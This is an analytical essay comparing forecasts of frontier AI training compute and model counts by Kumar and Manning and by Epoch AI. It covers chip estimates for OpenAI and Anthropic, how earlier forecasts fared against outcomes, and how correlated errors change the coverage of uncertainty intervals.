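Kumar and Manning forecast 12 to 38 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 27 to 81 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 "by 2027" refers to the start of 2027, so it should be compared with the first forecast, even though it looks more like the second. The 12 to 38 interval has an error factor of 1.8, the same as Epoch AI's scenarios would have with three equally uncertain, independent inputs. Much of the difference in width could therefore come from how the forecasts treat dependence between inputs. However, they also use different inputs, and Kumar and Manning give a 90% interval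 while Epoch AI gives a pair of extremes.

The forecasts also differ in their central values. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 models by the start of 2028, which is the top of Kumar and Manning's interval for almost the same date. The growth rate in Epoch AI's scenario is highest in the first years, so assuming a constant rate from 2027 to 2030 would understate its 2028 count and make the two forecasts look closer than they are. If Epoch AI's median is right, Kumar and Manning's interval is too low, and a correlation that widened it evenly in both directions would only partly fix that.

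### Two estimates of OpenAI's chips

Agreement between methods is a better test when the methods start from different evidence. Epoch AI has two such methods for estimating OpenAI's chips. One converts the company's disclosed electrical power into a number of chips. The other uses its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It divides the spending rate at the end of the year by the rental price of a chip.

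| Date | From power, H100e | From spending, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The medians for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is reassuring but also partly luck. With intervals this wide, the medians would be this close about one time in six if both intervals are right and the errors are independent.

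An analyst could combine the two estimates for 2025 by averaging their logarithms and giving more weight to the more certain one. The error factors are 1.32 for power and 1.45 for spending. If a and b are the logarithms of these error factors and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best weighted average has an error factor k given by

(ln k)² = (1 − ρ²)a²b² / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

If the errors in the power and spending estimates are independent, the power estimate gets 64% of the weight and the combined error factor is 1.25. The combined estimate is then 1.70 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million. At a correlation of 0.5, the error factor is 1.31, barely below the 1.32 from the power estimate alone. At 0.75, the best weight for the spending estimate is zero.

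An analyst who assumed independence when the correlation was 0.5 would publish a 90% interval that is too narrow and contains the true value only about 82% of the time.

The main inputs to the spending and power estimates are quite separate, so a mistake about the rental price of chips or the power draw of a server affects only one of them. But the power estimate also depends on what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks the figure refers to computing equipment alone, partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch finds surprisingly low. If the spending data helped lead Epoch to expect a higher number, the two estimates aren't fully independent. A correlation between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable.

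The choice makes almost no difference for a training run. Given the error factors estimated earlier for run share, utilization and duration, reducing the error factor for OpenAI's chips from 1.32 to 1.25 would reduce the error factor for its largest run only from 2.78 to 2.74.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending estimate is 32% higher, and its median lies above the top of the power interval. A gap at least this large would occur about 40% of the time with independent errors, so it doesn't show that either interval is too narrow. Both methods were also weaker that year. OpenAI rounded its power to 0.6 gigawatts, and rounding alone could cause an error of 8%, compared with under 3% in 2025. The spending method must infer the spending rate on one day from yearly totals. For example, at steady growth, OpenAI would have been spending about $24 billion a year by the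 end of 2025, 50% more than its total for the year. An error in the assumed growth pattern carries over directly to the estimated number of chips.

Epoch AI uses the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power at both dates and the spending method needs more assumptions. The disagreement still matters for forecasts. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Another year of growth at those rates would bring it to 7.9 million or 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2026. The two estimates would then differ by almost 50%, up from 6% a year earlier.

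Anthropic's interval is harder to judge because the figures for power and spending suggest different amounts of computing. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If the two companies had paid the same price per H100e and grown in the same pattern, that spending would imply about 680,000 H100e for Anthropic, well below the published interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. For price alone to account for the published median, Anthropic would have to pay over 40% less than OpenAI for the same computing power.

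Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, growth late in the year, and differences in accounting. Evidence from buildings supports the higher estimate. Two Amazon campuses probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented. The published interval may well be right, but the spending figures show that an estimate from a second method can fall outside it when prices and timing differ between companies.

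### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the observed numbers of models fell inside their 90% intervals. If the four years counted as independent checks, well-calibrated intervals would contain all four observed values 66% of the time. Intervals that contained the truth only 70% of the time would do so 24% of the time. The result favors good calibration over 70% coverage by a factor of 2.7, which is useful but far from conclusive. Intervals that were much too wide would be even more likely to contain all four values.

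The four years also weren't independent checks, because an error in the growth rate would have pushed the counts for several years in the same direction. In the extreme case, the four years amount to a single check, which good intervals pass 90% of the time and the weaker ones 70%.

A more serious problem is that Kumar and Manning fitted their inputs to the same period that the test covers. The test shows that the parts of the model fit together, since a badly built model could miss even the years it was fitted to. But it doesn't show how the model would have done for years its builders hadn't seen. The fit also used only about six yearly values. With six values from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice it, so any measure of year-to-year variation from this period is very uncertain.

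Epoch AI ran a stricter test of its own projections. It fitted trends to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models above each of four thresholds in 2024. On average, the predictions were off by 5 models. With data only up to 2019, before the first very large language models, they were off by 8.5. These are errors in the central predictions and don't measure how often the intervals contained the true number. The test also extrapolated training compute directly instead of building it up from investment, hardware and duration, so it couldn't reveal a missing correlation between those inputs.

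The first real test of Kumar and Manning's forecasts was their interval of 3 to 11 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of that year, has two models estimated to be above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI later named xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That brings the count to three, the bottom of the forecast interval.

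It is uncertain whether all three models belong in the count. Only Grok-3's estimate is labeled high-precision. The range for Claude Opus 4 is 5e25 to 2e26, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so Grok-3 and Grok 4 would count as one if Grok 4 was built on Grok-3's base model.

Other models could raise the number. The list's estimate for GPT-4.5, based on its benchmark scores, is 6.4e25 FLOP, but 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at 30% utilization would have performed 2.0e26 FLOP. Those chip and day counts are in the middle of the published ranges for that run. The list has no estimate for some other models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and doesn't cover the second half of the year.

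The true number therefore probably fell in the lower half of the forecast interval, but public data can't confirm this. Epoch AI's median of about 10 models by the start of 2026 looks high compared with the three or four identified, although undisclosed runs could account for some of the difference.

Counting models is hard at the lower threshold too. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 1e25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes fell short but can't rule out. Its benchmark-based estimates of compute were mostly off by a factor of 1.1 to 5. An analyst checking a forecast of model counts should therefore put an interval on the observed count as well.

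### How often a 90% interval would miss

In the five-factor example, the error factor of 2.7 gives a true 90% interval only if the medians and ranges are right and the errors are independent. The table shows how often the same interval would contain the true size of the run if one assumption changed at a time.

| What is really the case | Interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| Run share is correlated at −0.3 with chips, developer share and duration, and so is utilization with duration | 98% |
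| All the assumptions hold | 90% |
| Developer share and run share are correlated at 0.5 | 85% |
| Every factor's log standard deviation is a quarter larger than stated | 81% |
| Every pair is correlated at 0.3 | 75% |
| The median is wrong by a factor of 2.25 | 62% |
| Every pair is perfectly correlated | 57% |

The first row may support the published intervals. Several correlations within one developer's chain are probably negative, and the best-supported positive ones are between different companies' estimates, so an interval for a single run that assumes independence might even be too wide. But developer share and run share could still be positively correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would be enough to lower the interval's coverage from 90% to 85%.

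Analysts may also make up for ignoring correlation by giving each factor a generous range. To offset a missing correlation of 0.3 between every pair of factors, the stated log standard deviations would have to be 1.42 times the true ones. A factor with a published error factor of 2 would really have to be known to within a factor of 1.63. The few checks against company disclosures don't suggest that the ranges are that generous. The first count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the disclosed number, outside a typical interval for a single type of chip. The run share has the widest range, but too few runs are known to tell whether it is too wide.

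Both defenses assume that the central estimates are about right, but the disagreement about training's share of AI compute is a reason to doubt that. For 2024, Kumar and Manning report values of 40% and 90%. In a calculation that starts from the world's total AI compute, replacing one with the other changes the estimated size of the largest training run by a factor of 2.25. The table shows that an error of this size matters more than a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Adding correlation wouldn't correct the error, because it doesn't change the median in the lognormal model.

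Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as training, and each estimate could be reasonable under its own definition. For OpenAI in 2024, training's share is about 7% if only the final runs of released models count and about 74% if all R&D counts. Dean's 40% falls in between.

Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with a different training share, which keeps the disagreement visible. An analyst could instead give training shares of 40% and 90% equal weight in one simulation. In the five-factor example, that would raise the error factor from 2.7 to about 3.3, the same increase as from a correlation of 0.13 between every pair of factors. But readers couldn't tell from the single interval that much of the added width came from one question that better data or a clearer definition could answer.

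The disagreement affects forecasts of model counts less, because those counts change slowly with compute. Giving every model 2.25 times as much compute would raise Kumar and Manning's median forecast of the number of models above 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2028 from 81 to roughly 104, which is still well inside their 90% interval.
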